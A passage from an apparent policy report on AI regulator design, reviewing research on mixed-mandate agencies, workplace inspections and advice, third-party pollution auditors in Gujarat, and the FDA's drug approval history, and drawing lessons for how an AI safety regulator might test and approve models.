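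Now suppose the agency hires two advocates and pays each only if their side wins. Each wins with probability 0.21, so a bonus of 4.8 is enough to cover the cost of searching, and the agency pays a total of 2 on average. *Partisan Advocates* extends this research to contracts that can also reward the information itself, and finds that partisan agents are still cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

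An AI regulator could use this idea on its own tests. One team would argue that a test catches dangerous models, while another would earn its bonuses and promotions by finding dangerous models that pass. The agency would need someone else who understands both sides well enough to judge between them. It would also need two sets of experts, when it may have trouble hiring one.

### When one agency should have both duties

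*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012) models the choice between giving two duties to one agency and dividing them between two agencies. Its example is offshore oil, where the government wants both to prevent a large spill and to collect taxes from drilling. A politician values preventing a spill without collecting the taxes at α, collecting the taxes despite a spill at 1 − α, and achieving both at 1 + δ, where δ is above zero.

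The total budget is 1. Half the time, outside conditions are bad for a given goal and any money spent on it is wasted. Otherwise, the chance of achieving the goal equals the share of the budget spent on it. A combined agency sees the conditions for both goals before dividing the money. With two agencies, the politician has to divide the budget in advance, and neither agency can pass its share to the other.

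If α is 0.5, δ is 1 and the conditions for the two goals are unrelated, the combined agency is worth 0.438 to the politician on average, and the separate agencies are worth 0.313. The combined agency does better because it can move money out of a hopeless task. If conditions are always either good for both goals or bad for both, each arrangement is worth 0.375 on average.

Carrigan concludes that the ability to coordinate is most valuable when conditions affect the two goals in unrelated ways. The payoffs in this example suggest that it is more valuable still when whatever helps one goal always hurts the other. In that case the combined agency is worth 0.5 and the separate agencies 0.25, a bigger gap than in the unrelated case.

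Combining the duties has a cost if the agency doesn't know which goal the politician cares about more. With α at 0.9, so that the politician cares mainly about spills, and conditions again unrelated, the results are:

| Arrangement | Average value to the politician |
|---|---|
| One agency that knows the politician's priority | 0.478 |
| Two agencies | 0.450 |
| One agency that thinks either priority is equally likely | 0.438 |
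| One agency that is sure the politician cares mainly about taxes | 0.318 |

The agency in the third row splits its money evenly between the two goals whenever conditions are good for both, and this is enough to make separation the better choice. Carrigan infers from the last row that, oddly, a politician would prefer an agency that is unsure of its priorities to one that has misunderstood them.

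All of this assumes that the agency tries to do what the politician wants. Carrigan contrasts this with a model by the political scientist Michael Ting, in which officials have their own preferences. In Ting's model, a politician will consider combining two tasks only if officials want to do less of both than the politician does.

### Reviewing models and building the tests

Carrigan's reasoning fairly strongly supports having one agency both review AI models and build the tests it uses. Reviewers find out which tests give unclear results, and test developers need access to models that companies haven't released yet. When several companies submit models in the same month, test developers can help with reviews, and in a quiet month reviewers can work on tests. Staff are less likely to be confused about priorities than in an agency that also collects taxes, though they may still disagree about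 how to divide spending between this month's reviews and a test that will take two years to build.

The biggest danger is probably that the agency will trust its own tests too much. Carrigan's model can't capture this because it assumes the agency wants only what the politician wants and reads outside conditions correctly.

In the earlier example where an unsafe product would cause harm of 1,000, passing the test wasn't enough for approval, because the test let through 20% of unsafe products. Suppose the agency uses that test to review AI models, and the people who built the test, though honest and diligent, believe it lets through only 5% of unsafe ones. They will put a passing model's chance of being safe at 0.994, just above the threshold, and approve it. They will expect an average gain of 3.55 for each model tested, but the public will lose an average of 11.45.

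An outside laboratory could be just as attached to its own test, but it couldn't approve models based on the results. The regulator's reviewers would be freer to say that the test was poor. A regulator that builds its own tests therefore needs someone else to check how often those tests miss dangerous models.

### Choosing among the remedies

A regulator with competing duties can rank them. Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016), in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus*, show that when attention is scarce, an organisation does best to coordinate only a few tasks closely, which means setting priorities. Carrigan and Poole note that some agencies have succeeded by emphasising a primary mission, but that the goals they neglect matter too. An agency may also concentrate on whatever is easiest to achieve or measure. Ranking safety above growth would help an agency responsible for both safety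 and promoting the industry, but ranking reviews above test development would do little more than formalise the existing 94/6 split.

Ring-fenced money deals more directly with neglect. It guarantees effort on tests even if officials get little credit for them, provided that the legislature reserves more than the agency would have spent anyway. But it also prevents the agency from moving test developers to reviews in a busy month. A rule that applied over a whole year would keep most of the benefit and let the agency move staff when needed.

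Separate divisions within one agency would let managers treat reviewers and test developers differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when tasks are divided between two workers, one should do the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other should do the rest. The employer can then give the first worker strong incentives without distorting the second worker's effort. In an AI regulator, this would mean deadlines for reviewers but not for test developers. Reviewers could still meet their deadlines by reading less carefully, because speed and care are parts of the same job.

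Carrigan and Poole add that managers can separate staff informally by putting them in different places, hiring people with different professional backgrounds or giving them separate computer systems. Each of these makes it harder to share information, and sharing information is the main reason to give one agency both duties. A sensible compromise would be to give the two groups of staff separate managers and budgets but have them share a building and test results.

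The most complete way to separate the two duties is to have a sister agency build tests while the regulator decides on approvals. Reviews then can't take staff away from research, and the regulator has less reason to defend a bad test. But the sister agency may struggle to get access to unreleased models, it may build tests that reviewers don't need, and the regulator could ignore its work. A law creating two agencies would therefore have to give the test builders access to models and require the regulator to explain any decision not to use their tests. If the legislature can't secure that access, it would probably do better to keep both duties in one agency, protect the research budget and pay an outside body to look for dangerous models that pass the tests.

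## Performance scores of single-purpose and mixed-purpose agencies

Theory gives reasons to expect an agency with two duties to do either worse or better than a specialised one. To find out which happens in practice, Carrigan compared performance scores for 144 U.S. federal agencies. Thirty-eight of them were mixed-purpose, meaning they ran both regulatory and non-regulatory programmes. These agencies scored about nine points lower on average than the rest, on a scale from 0 to 100.

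### How the budget office scored programmes

From 2002 to 2008, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) graded nearly every federal programme with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. Agency staff drafted the answers, OMB examiners reviewed them, and the agency could appeal. The questions covered a programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results section, because a programme can be well planned and managed but still achieve little.

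*Guidance for Completing 2008 PARTs* (Brown, 2008) lists five results questions for all programmes: whether the programme was on track to meet its long-term goals, had met its annual targets, had become more efficient, compared well with similar programmes, and had been found effective by independent evaluations. The possible answers were yes, to a large extent, to a small extent, and no. Regulatory programmes had a sixth question, whether they had met their goals at the lowest cost to society and maximised net benefits. Under OMB's *Instructions for the Program Assessment Rating Tool* (2004), examiners relied more on professional judgment where they had no hard evidence.

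Carrigan averaged each programme's results over the years, then averaged the programmes within each agency, giving more weight to better-funded programmes. This turned 1,062 programmes into 144 agency scores, ranging from 2.5 to 93.25. OMB and the agencies had already sorted the programmes into seven types, such as regulation, research and development, and loans. Carrigan counted an agency as mixed-purpose if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one programme of another type.

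This method doesn't handle safety research well. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 2004 that it was difficult to define the unit that OMB should assess. A regulator could count as purely regulatory if OMB scored its laboratory as part of its regulatory programme, but would count as mixed-purpose if OMB scored the laboratory separately. A research programme can also have its own label and targets and still exist mainly to help the people who review products, whereas Carrigan assumes that a programme with a non-regulatory label has goals separate from regulation.

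### The size of the gap

| Type of agency | Number | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 | 20.2 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 20.3 |
| Does both | 38 | 47.9 | 18.6 |

Carrigan then adjusted for each agency's funding and political leaning (as rated by academics, journalists and think-tank staff). Mixed-purpose agencies scored 9.5 points lower than the others, with a standard error of 3.6. A second analysis adjusted for funding and compared agencies within the same department. The gap was again 9.5 points, with a standard error of 4.1. The true gap probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so it could be anywhere from one or two points to 17 or 18.

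According to Carrigan, the estimate suggests that separating the two kinds of work would raise an average mixed-purpose regulator's score by 20 percent. That is a bold reading, because the estimate comes from comparing different agencies and doesn't show what would happen to one agency after a split. Tasks that need close coordination might also be done less well if they were separated.

The 9.5-point estimate compares the 38 mixed-purpose agencies with 106 others, 95 of which don't regulate anything. A legislature designing an AI regulator would instead want to compare the 38 with the 11 that only regulate. That gap is larger, at 15.4 points, but the standard deviations in the table imply that it could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 30 points. The 11 scores range from 40 to 93, so replacing the highest scorer with another agency at 40 would lower the group's average by nearly 5 points.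 A Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book puts mixed-purpose regulators 32 percent below other regulators, but their average of 47.9 is only 24 percent below the other group's 63.3.

In mixed-purpose agencies, regulatory programmes scored an average of 49.0 and other programmes 48.2. If the other work crowded out regulation, as critics of regulators with several duties usually argue, the regulatory programmes should have scored lower. Carrigan also found no clear relationship between an agency's score and the share of its budget that went to regulation.

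But the scores cover only goals that somebody had agreed to measure, so they could easily miss the kind of neglect that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. If inspectors met their annual target for visits by looking less carefully at each site, their programme could still score well.

### Agencies that combine research with other work

Carrigan repeated the department-adjusted comparison for the six other types of programme. Each row below shows the estimated score of agencies that combined one type of programme with any other type, relative to all remaining agencies.

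| Programme type combined with others | Difference in score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Services provided by federal staff | −11.0 | 3.9 |
| Regulation | −9.5 | 4.1 |
| Loans and other credit | −7.7 | 6.7 |
| Block and formula grants | −7.1 | 4.5 |
| Competitive grants | −4.5 | 3.8 |
| Research and development | +0.7 | 4.4 |
| Buying assets and services | +5.4 | 4.8 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Carrigan concludes that combining programmes doesn't generally harm performance but is a particular problem for regulators. But the estimates for credit and block grants are fairly close to the one for regulation, and the standard errors are too large to tell them apart.

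The research result is the most relevant to AI safety, because a duty to fund safety research would typically give a regulator a research programme to run alongside its reviews. If combining research with other work always distracted managers or confused staff, the agencies that combined them should have scored lower. There is no sign that they did, which is mild evidence against the idea that any second task makes an agency worse.

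This estimate is weak evidence, however. Most of the 144 agencies don't regulate, so it may mainly reflect agencies that combine research with grants or procurement. The comparison group includes any mixed-purpose regulators that do no research, and their low scores would make research look better. The estimate is also imprecise, since the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −8 to +9.

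A direct test would compare regulators that run research programmes with those that don't, but it would probably be inconclusive with these data. Even if half of the 38 mixed-purpose agencies did research, the two halves would have to differ by about 12 points before anyone could rule out chance, and none of the differences in the table is that large.

A duty to promote safe practice can also include advice and training. If the regulator's own employees provided these, OMB would probably have classed the work as a service provided by federal staff, the type with the largest estimated drop (−11.0). That category also includes issuing visas, so the estimate is weak evidence about safety advice. But anyone who cites the +0.7 in favour of giving a regulator this duty should also mention the −11.0. Paying outside laboratories to do the research might have counted as a competitive grant programme,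 for which the estimate is −4.5 and could easily be due to chance.

### What staff knew about their agency's goals

The usual explanation for poor performance at mixed-purpose agencies is goal ambiguity. Researchers such as Chun and Rainey had measured ambiguity by reading agencies' plans and reports. Carrigan instead used surveys of federal employees from 2006 and 2008, each with more than 200,000 responses, and measured the share of an agency's staff who strongly agreed with the statement "I know how my work relates to the agency's goals and priorities."

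On average, 29.1 percent of staff in mixed-purpose agencies strongly agreed, compared with 32.3 percent elsewhere, a small but statistically significant difference. Agencies where this share was seven percentage points higher tended to have results scores about four points higher.

When Carrigan added the survey measure to the first comparison, the gap between mixed-purpose agencies and the rest fell from 9.5 points to 8.2. Goal ambiguity, measured this way, accounts for about 14 percent of the gap. Two other versions of the measure give similar results. The share is about 19 percent when the measure is the average strength of agreement, and about 9 percent when it combines the statement with two others about how managers communicate and review goals. In the comparison within departments, the survey measure accounts for almost none of the gap.

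A better measure of ambiguity might explain more, because employees can know how their own work relates to the agency's goals and still disagree about which goal comes first. Carrigan notes, however, that errors in the survey measure could make ambiguity look more or less important than it is.

OMB's scoring rules may also have created part of the link between clear goals and good scores. Under Brown's guidance, a programme automatically got a "no" for progress on its long-term goals if it had no approved long-term measures, and a "no" for meeting its annual targets if it had no approved annual measures. With the default weights, a programme that failed both questions could lose 40 percent of its results score, however good its work was. Scientists trying to measure a danger that nobody had measured before would be especially likely to lose points this way, unless OMB accepted interim milestones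 instead.

### Politics, selection and easy targets

President George W. Bush's administration designed and ran the scoring system, and agencies that outsiders rated as more conservative got higher scores. The difference between an agency about as liberal as the Department of Labor and one about as conservative as the Department of the Interior was associated with a score increase of around 11 points, slightly more than the estimated effect of mixing regulation with other work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Bush Administration's Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART)*, observers disagreed about whether the tool validly assessed programmes' effectiveness.

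Political bias would distort Carrigan's comparison only if mixed-purpose agencies differed in political leaning from other agencies. There is little sign that they did, because the gap in scores was 9.0 points before the first adjustment and 9.5 after it.

Some of the political pattern may reflect real differences in performance. In *Reconsidering the Politics-Administration Divide*, Krause and Lewis (2024) combined dozens of performance measures for 139 agencies from 2002 to 2022. They found that agencies whose leanings conflicted with the president's performed worse than agencies whose leanings matched. The gap emerged after the president's first year and then grew. They say this is partly because presidents often try to change agencies with conflicting leanings in ways that disrupt their work. Their main analysis compares each agency with itself over time, so it can't show whether mixed-purpose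 agencies do worse than others. But somebody could use their data to repeat Carrigan's comparison without relying on one administration's examiners.

A more serious problem is that Congress doesn't assign mandates at random. It may give several jobs to the agencies that face the hardest problems, and those agencies would score badly under any mandate. Adjusting for the department removes differences between, say, Labor and the Treasury, but not differences between two agencies within Labor. Carrigan considers whether poor performance leads Congress to change an agency's structure. If Congress had broken up the worst mixed-purpose agencies, only the better ones would have remained in the data, and the gap would look smaller than it is. This is a fair reply to the concern that performance affects structure, but it doesn't address the possibility that Congress gave mixed-purpose agencies the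 hardest problems in the first place.

The agencies also had different goals. Each agreed its targets with OMB, so a good negotiator could have ended up with easier ones. Carrigan thinks it unlikely that OMB demanded more from mixed-purpose agencies, because examiners scored one programme at a time and other officials reviewed the goals. Even so, a score of 60 may not represent the same achievement at every agency. The score is also a poor measure of how much harm a safety regulator prevents, because the regulator could meet every target and still miss the danger that eventually causes an accident.

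### Helping and restraining the same firms

Mixed-purpose agencies have at least two programmes by definition, while a single-purpose agency may have only one. Some of the gap might therefore come from the number of programmes an agency runs. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018) reports that federal agencies with more programmes do perform worse. This seems to be largely because they are more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or firms, which hurts performance partly by making staff less certain about priorities.

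This finding is more useful for designing an AI regulator than the original nine-point gap. A duty to promote the AI industry would require the regulator to support the same developers it has to restrain. Paying an independent laboratory to develop a test for dangerous capabilities would create much less conflict, since the test could count against a developer as easily as in its favour. Advice to developers is harder to classify because it helps a firm win approval, which is a kind of support, but does so by getting the firm to meet the reviewers' standard.

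The 2018 article is a follow-up by the same researcher and also studies U.S. federal agencies. Independent replications of either result are hard to find. If the explanation is right, a regulator could reduce the conflict by publishing its advice for all developers instead of coaching individual firms through their applications.

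## Field studies of inspection, penalties, advice and independent testing

Field studies compare the tools that different mandates give regulators, such as inspections, fines, advice and independent tests, rather than whole agencies. Regulators sometimes use these tools on firms chosen at random, but no legislature assigns mandates at random. A field study can therefore show that inspections prevent injuries, but not that an agency does better when inspecting is its only job.

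Many of the studies come from workplace safety, which American law has divided between two bodies since the early 1970s. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes rules, inspects workplaces and fines employers. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) does research and recommends standards, but can't penalise anyone. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) reports that American workplace deaths have since fallen by almost two-thirds. The fall is weak evidence that the split was a good idea, because people also moved into less dangerous industries and machines took over some of the dangerous work.

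A separate research body may be easier to cut than the regulator. Schubert and colleagues report that the current U.S. government closed some OSHA offices but moved to dismiss almost all of NIOSH's employees.

Some states run their own workplace safety agencies and divide the work differently. In Washington State, one department employs the inspectors, the advisers who help firms on request, and a research team that studies the results of inspections and advice.

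### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that Cal/OSHA had not inspected. All were single-site firms with at least 10 employees, and each pair came from the same industry and part of the state.

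Levine (2012) summarised the results in testimony to Congress. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of workers' compensation claims by 26 percent, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment. The estimated effect was +2.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.5 to +5.8. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero but much less precise, so a fall of up to 8 percent remains possible.

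Levine estimated very roughly that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. That figure assumes that all injury costs fell by 26 percent. If they fell only in proportion to the number of injuries, the saving would be about $83,000.

The researchers counted compensation claims because firms' own injury logs can be misleading. OSHA inspectors often tell firms to keep better records, so a log may show more injuries after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. After OSHA fined a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. An AI regulator that judged itself by the number of incidents developers reported would have the same problem.

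The study was somewhat weaker than the clinical trial to which Levine likened it. The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they found comparison firms by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. For these reasons, the U.S. Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as moderate in a review, though it noted that injuries at the two groups of firms had followed similar trends before the inspections.

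Federal data are consistent with this. OSHA allocated some inspections at random, and *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. The paper also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to visit. OSHA oversees about 8 million workplaces and, even with the states' help, can visit less than 1 percent of them (Conversable Economist, *Improving Regulatory Targeting*, 2024). Good research on where to send inspectors might therefore help OSHA as much as doubling their number.

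An AI regulator would benefit less from this kind of research. It would oversee so few frontier developers that it could inspect them all, and it wouldn't have thousands of past accidents to show where the next one is likely. Its inspectors would mainly need to know what to look for during an inspection.

Less careful studies tend to report larger effects. Schubert and colleagues pooled 12 studies and found a 25 percent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, but individual results varied greatly, and the two most recent studies, when combined, showed a reduction of only 11 percent. The 9 percent reduction from random inspections is probably a better guide.

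### Penalties

An inspection combines coercion and help. The inspector may order a repair, explain a hazard nobody had noticed, or prompt the manager to think about safety. Levine mentions all three as possible reasons for the fall in injuries, but the California data can't separate their effects.

One way to separate the effects of inspections and penalties is to compare inspections that end in a penalty with those that don't. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 43 studies of enforcement and found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and weaker evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. Schubert and colleagues report that high penalties seem to work and low ones don't.

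But some of the apparent effect of penalties on injuries is probably due to which firms are penalised. Inspectors penalise the firms where they find something wrong, and those firms have more injuries left to prevent than firms that were already safe.

### Advice in Washington State

Washington State's records allow a comparison of inspections with advice. Employers there can request a consultation, in which an adviser identifies hazards. *Injury Claims after Inspection* (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 2018) explains that employers must correct any violations the adviser finds but aren't cited for them. The advice therefore has some legal force.

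*DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023* (Foley, 2025) measured how the rate of compensation claims changed from the year of a visit to the following year. The table gives five-year averages for firms with fixed sites, such as factories, and for firms whose work moves around, such as builders and hauliers.

| | Fixed sites | Non-fixed sites |
|---|---|---|
| No visit | −1.2% | −3.1% |
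| Inspection | −21.8% | −6.8% |
| Consultation | −21.3% | +13.8% |

At fixed sites, advice appears to work as well as inspection. The longer record is similar, as claims since 1999 have fallen by an average of 15.2 percent after inspections and 12.6 percent after consultations. At non-fixed sites, claims rose after consultations, but the numbers are small, with only 42 such firms in Foley's most recent year of data.

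An earlier study gives reason to doubt the size of these effects. Foley, Fan and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of regulatory enforcement and consultation visits on workers' compensation claims*, pooled ten years of visits and found that claims fell only 4 percent more at inspected workplaces than at uninspected ones. They were more cautious about consultations, which they said might have similar results.

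The main difficulty is selection. An employer who asks for advice is likely to care about safety already, or to have just had a bad year. Suppose a firm that averages 10 claims a year has 14 in one year, purely by bad luck, and calls in an adviser. If it has 10 the next year, claims have fallen by 29 percent, even if the advice was worthless. Foley adjusts for a firm's claims in the two years before the year of the visit, but this doesn't fully remove the effect of a spike in the visit year.

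Inspections have a similar problem, because about two-thirds of those in Foley's latest sample were unplanned, and many of these followed complaints or serious injuries. But planned inspections at fixed sites were followed by a five-year average fall of 22.7 percent, slightly more than the 20.6 percent for unplanned ones, so recovery from a bad year is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Consultations can't be checked this way because they are all voluntary.

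Selection can be even stronger when a programme rewards good results. Members of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise firms with good safety systems, have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but Levine points out that firms must have a below-average rate to join and to stay in.

Foley's results suggest that advisers did much of their good on hazards that no rule covered. Washington has no specific rule on the hazards that cause musculoskeletal disorders such as back strain. When Foley left those claims out, the average fall after consultations at fixed sites was 10.7 percent instead of 21.3 percent, while the fall after inspections hardly changed. With so few consultations, this could be due to chance, but it is encouraging for the use of advisers in a field like AI, where many dangers don't yet have a rule.

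### Random trials of advice

Two trials avoided the selection problem by choosing at random which firms would get advice. *A randomised controlled study to evaluate the effectiveness of targeted occupational health* (Hogg-Johnson, Robson and colleagues, 2012) covered Ontario manufacturers with poor injury records. Some were offered advice, some were inspected, and some got neither. The trial found no effect on injuries from either advice or inspection. A likely reason, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of targeted OHS labour inspections* (2012), is that inspectors had recently visited many of the untargeted firms anyway.

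The other trial took place in Norwegian home-care services, whose staff have high rates of sick leave. Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, followed 96 municipalities. Labour inspectors visited one group, ran a workshop for representatives of another and left the third alone. Neither inspections nor workshops had a statistically significant effect on employees' health or sick leave over the next 12 to 18 months.

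The Norwegian result is weak evidence against advice. Only 42 percent of employees answered the first questionnaire, 65 percent of those later dropped out, and the COVID-19 pandemic began within a year of the visits. Back pain and mental distress also take longer to respond to better management than cuts and falls do. Still, advice did not clearly work in any randomised trial covered here, whereas random inspections reduced injuries in California and in the federal programme.

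Combining inspections with consultations may be better than using either alone. Schubert and colleagues cite two studies in which managers made more safety improvements if a consultation followed the inspection. They also cite an American study suggesting that inspections and consultations together reduce deaths more than inspections alone.

### Planning to use fewer toxic chemicals

Massachusetts has gone further than most governments in making safer methods easier to adopt. Under the Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, firms that use large amounts of listed chemicals must report their use every year, pay an annual fee and write a plan every two years for using less. A planner trained and certified by the state must approve the plan, as *Program assessment at the 20 year mark* explains, but the firm doesn't have to carry it out.

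Three bodies share the work. The state's environmental regulator collects the reports and enforces the law. An Office of Technical Assistance, which has no regulatory powers, visits firms and gives free, confidential advice. The Toxics Use Reduction Institute trains planners, gives grants, runs a laboratory and sponsors research into safer materials. Firms are presumably more willing to show their problems to advisers who are separate from the regulator.

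The fees pay for training, grants and advice, according to the Toxics Use Reduction Institute's *Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)*. Unlike typical application fees, they support a duty to promote safe practice. The mandate isn't purely such a duty, because the Toxics Use Reduction Institute (2026) also describes making Massachusetts businesses more competitive as a core objective of the Act. Using less solvent can serve both aims, since the firm also buys less, but the aims would conflict if the safer chemical cost more.

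Massachusetts compared firms that its advisers had visited with firms they hadn't. More of the visited firms made progress, and the state estimated that the visits were associated with a reduction of 63 million pounds of chemicals over six years. However, the state was evaluating its own programme, and the visited firms had agreed to let an adviser in, so they may already have been more willing to change. An independent statistical study also found that the advice helped explain reductions in chemical use and waste, which makes it less likely that this willingness accounts for the whole difference.

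Other states adopted similar planning laws, which require firms to study their own operations and plan improvements but don't limit pollution or prescribe a method for reducing it. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) calls this approach management-based regulation and finds that plants subject to it reduced their reported releases of toxic chemicals by more than other plants did. This is better evidence than the Massachusetts comparison because plants didn't choose whether the law applied to them. However, the states that chose to pass such laws may have been cleaning up faster for other reasons.

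Bennear's data also came from the plants. Suppose a plant releases 100 tonnes of a chemical but reports only 80 because nobody has measured one of its vents. A planning law makes the managers check the vent, and they then cut releases to 90 tonnes and report all 90. Actual releases have fallen by 10 percent, but reported releases have risen by 12.5 percent. A plant that wanted to look good could instead report a reduction it hadn't made. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that better monitoring can move reported releases in either direction, depending on how well the regulator can verify them.

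AI developers that write their own safety plans could produce equally ambiguous evidence. If a developer reports fewer dangerous behaviours a year after writing a plan, it may have made its models safer, or it may have searched less thoroughly for those behaviours.

### Who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly self-interested reporting can go wrong and how to improve it. Certain highly polluting factories there must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories over two years.

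Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid that auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees. Factories under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than the cost of a proper audit, so their auditors probably skipped some measurements.

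The old system produced nearly useless information. Auditors reported that 93 percent of factories were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, and placed 73 percent of them just under it. Back-checks at the same factories found that 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories covered by the new ones. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

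Factories under the new rules also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, with most of the reduction in water pollution. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is because honest reports led factories to clean up where the regulator was likely to punish them. When its inspectors found pollution at more than 10 times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power over 70 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent of the time for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

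The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors' pollution readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The researchers also argue that the reforms depend on one another. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would help less if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results might fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

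The Gujarat experiment is good evidence against letting AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators. It is weaker evidence about where the money should come from, because its central fund was raised for the study, not through a levy on factories. A levy on developers would probably work about as well if they had no say in who received the money, but they might lobby to keep the levy small.

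Back-checks would also be harder to use on AI models. The engineering colleges could catch a false reading because everybody agreed on how to measure soot. Suppose an AI evaluator honestly uses the test from the earlier example, which passes 20 of every 100 unsafe models. A back-checker who runs the same test will probably pass the same 20, and the evaluator would then earn a bonus for accuracy even though both checks passed unsafe models.

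One remedy is to test evaluators on cases where the regulator already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could train a dangerous behaviour into a model, give the model to several evaluators and pay them according to whether they found it. This would reveal both careless evaluators and weak tests, but only for dangers the regulator had thought to plant.

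### Does help work without enforcement?

None of these studies tests help in a place without enforcement. Employers in Washington have to fix what the advisers find. In Norway, labour inspectors led the workshops, and in Massachusetts, advisers visited firms that the law already required to report and plan. In Gujarat, better information reduced pollution mainly where the regulator punished heavily. The evidence for advice on its own comes from voluntary programmes, where selection is a serious problem, and from two randomised trials in which advice had no detectable effect.

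Enforcement alone has better support, but inspectors also explain hazards and suggest repairs, so it includes some help. The evidence suggests that advice and research add something to enforcement but are a poor substitute for it. This favours giving an AI safety regulator both a blocking power and a duty to promote safe practice. There is less reason to expect much from a body that can only advise, unless developers have their own reasons for wanting its advice.

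### Rare disasters

All the outcomes in these studies are common enough to count, but the worst AI accidents would be too rare. Suppose a certain kind of disaster happens once in every 10,000 years of a firm's operation. The 409 uninspected firms in California, followed for five years, provide about 2,000 firm-years. There is an 82 percent chance that none of them would have had such a disaster, so even inspections that prevented every one would probably have shown no benefit. To reliably detect a halving of the risk, researchers would need to see about 45 disasters among uninspected firms, and it would take about 1,100 years for 409 firms to have that many.

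A drop in ordinary injuries doesn't reliably indicate a lower risk of catastrophe, because the precautions that prevent falls may do nothing to prevent an explosion. Foley's Washington data also include only firms that reported working hours in every quarter, so they would leave out a firm that closed after a catastrophe.

The Gujarat experiment measured routine pollution through audits, back-checks and a survey about six months after the last audit visits. It shows that independent auditors can report a known danger more honestly, but not that they would notice early signs of an unfamiliar one. Bennear's data likewise cover the chemicals that plants knew they were releasing.

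The Massachusetts programme comes closest to dealing with rare disasters, because it tries to reduce how much dangerous material firms use. A factory that has stopped using a toxic gas can't leak it, and the state can check that the factory has stopped without waiting for an accident. An AI regulator could similarly check whether a developer had removed a hazardous capability from a model before release, if it had a test that could distinguish a removed capability from a hidden one.

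## The drug regulator's record: delay, deadlines and the testing that approval creates

Researchers have studied the FDA's blocking power more closely than almost any other regulator's. Congress has changed the agency's mandate several times, so researchers can compare its behaviour before and after each change. These comparisons are harder to interpret than a randomised trial because Congress often acted after a scandal, when companies and doctors were also changing their behaviour.

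The first federal drug law, in 1906, gave the government no power to block most drugs before they went on sale. Officials could inspect products and remove bad ones from sale, but Carpenter and Ezell date the FDA's review of drugs before sale to the 1930s. Under the 1938 law, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. The company could then sell the drug unless the agency objected in time, usually within 60 days.

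Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, exposed the gaps in this system. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, describes how Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the drug off the American market because its testing was inadequate. But companies could still hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide this way, and women who took it early in pregnancy gave birth to ten babies with deformities.

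Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe and gave the FDA control over human trials. A drug no longer went on sale automatically if the agency took too long to review it.

### The cost of a stricter standard

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the best-known attempt to measure what patients lost because of the 1962 law. It counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had sold before. An average of 41.5 a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

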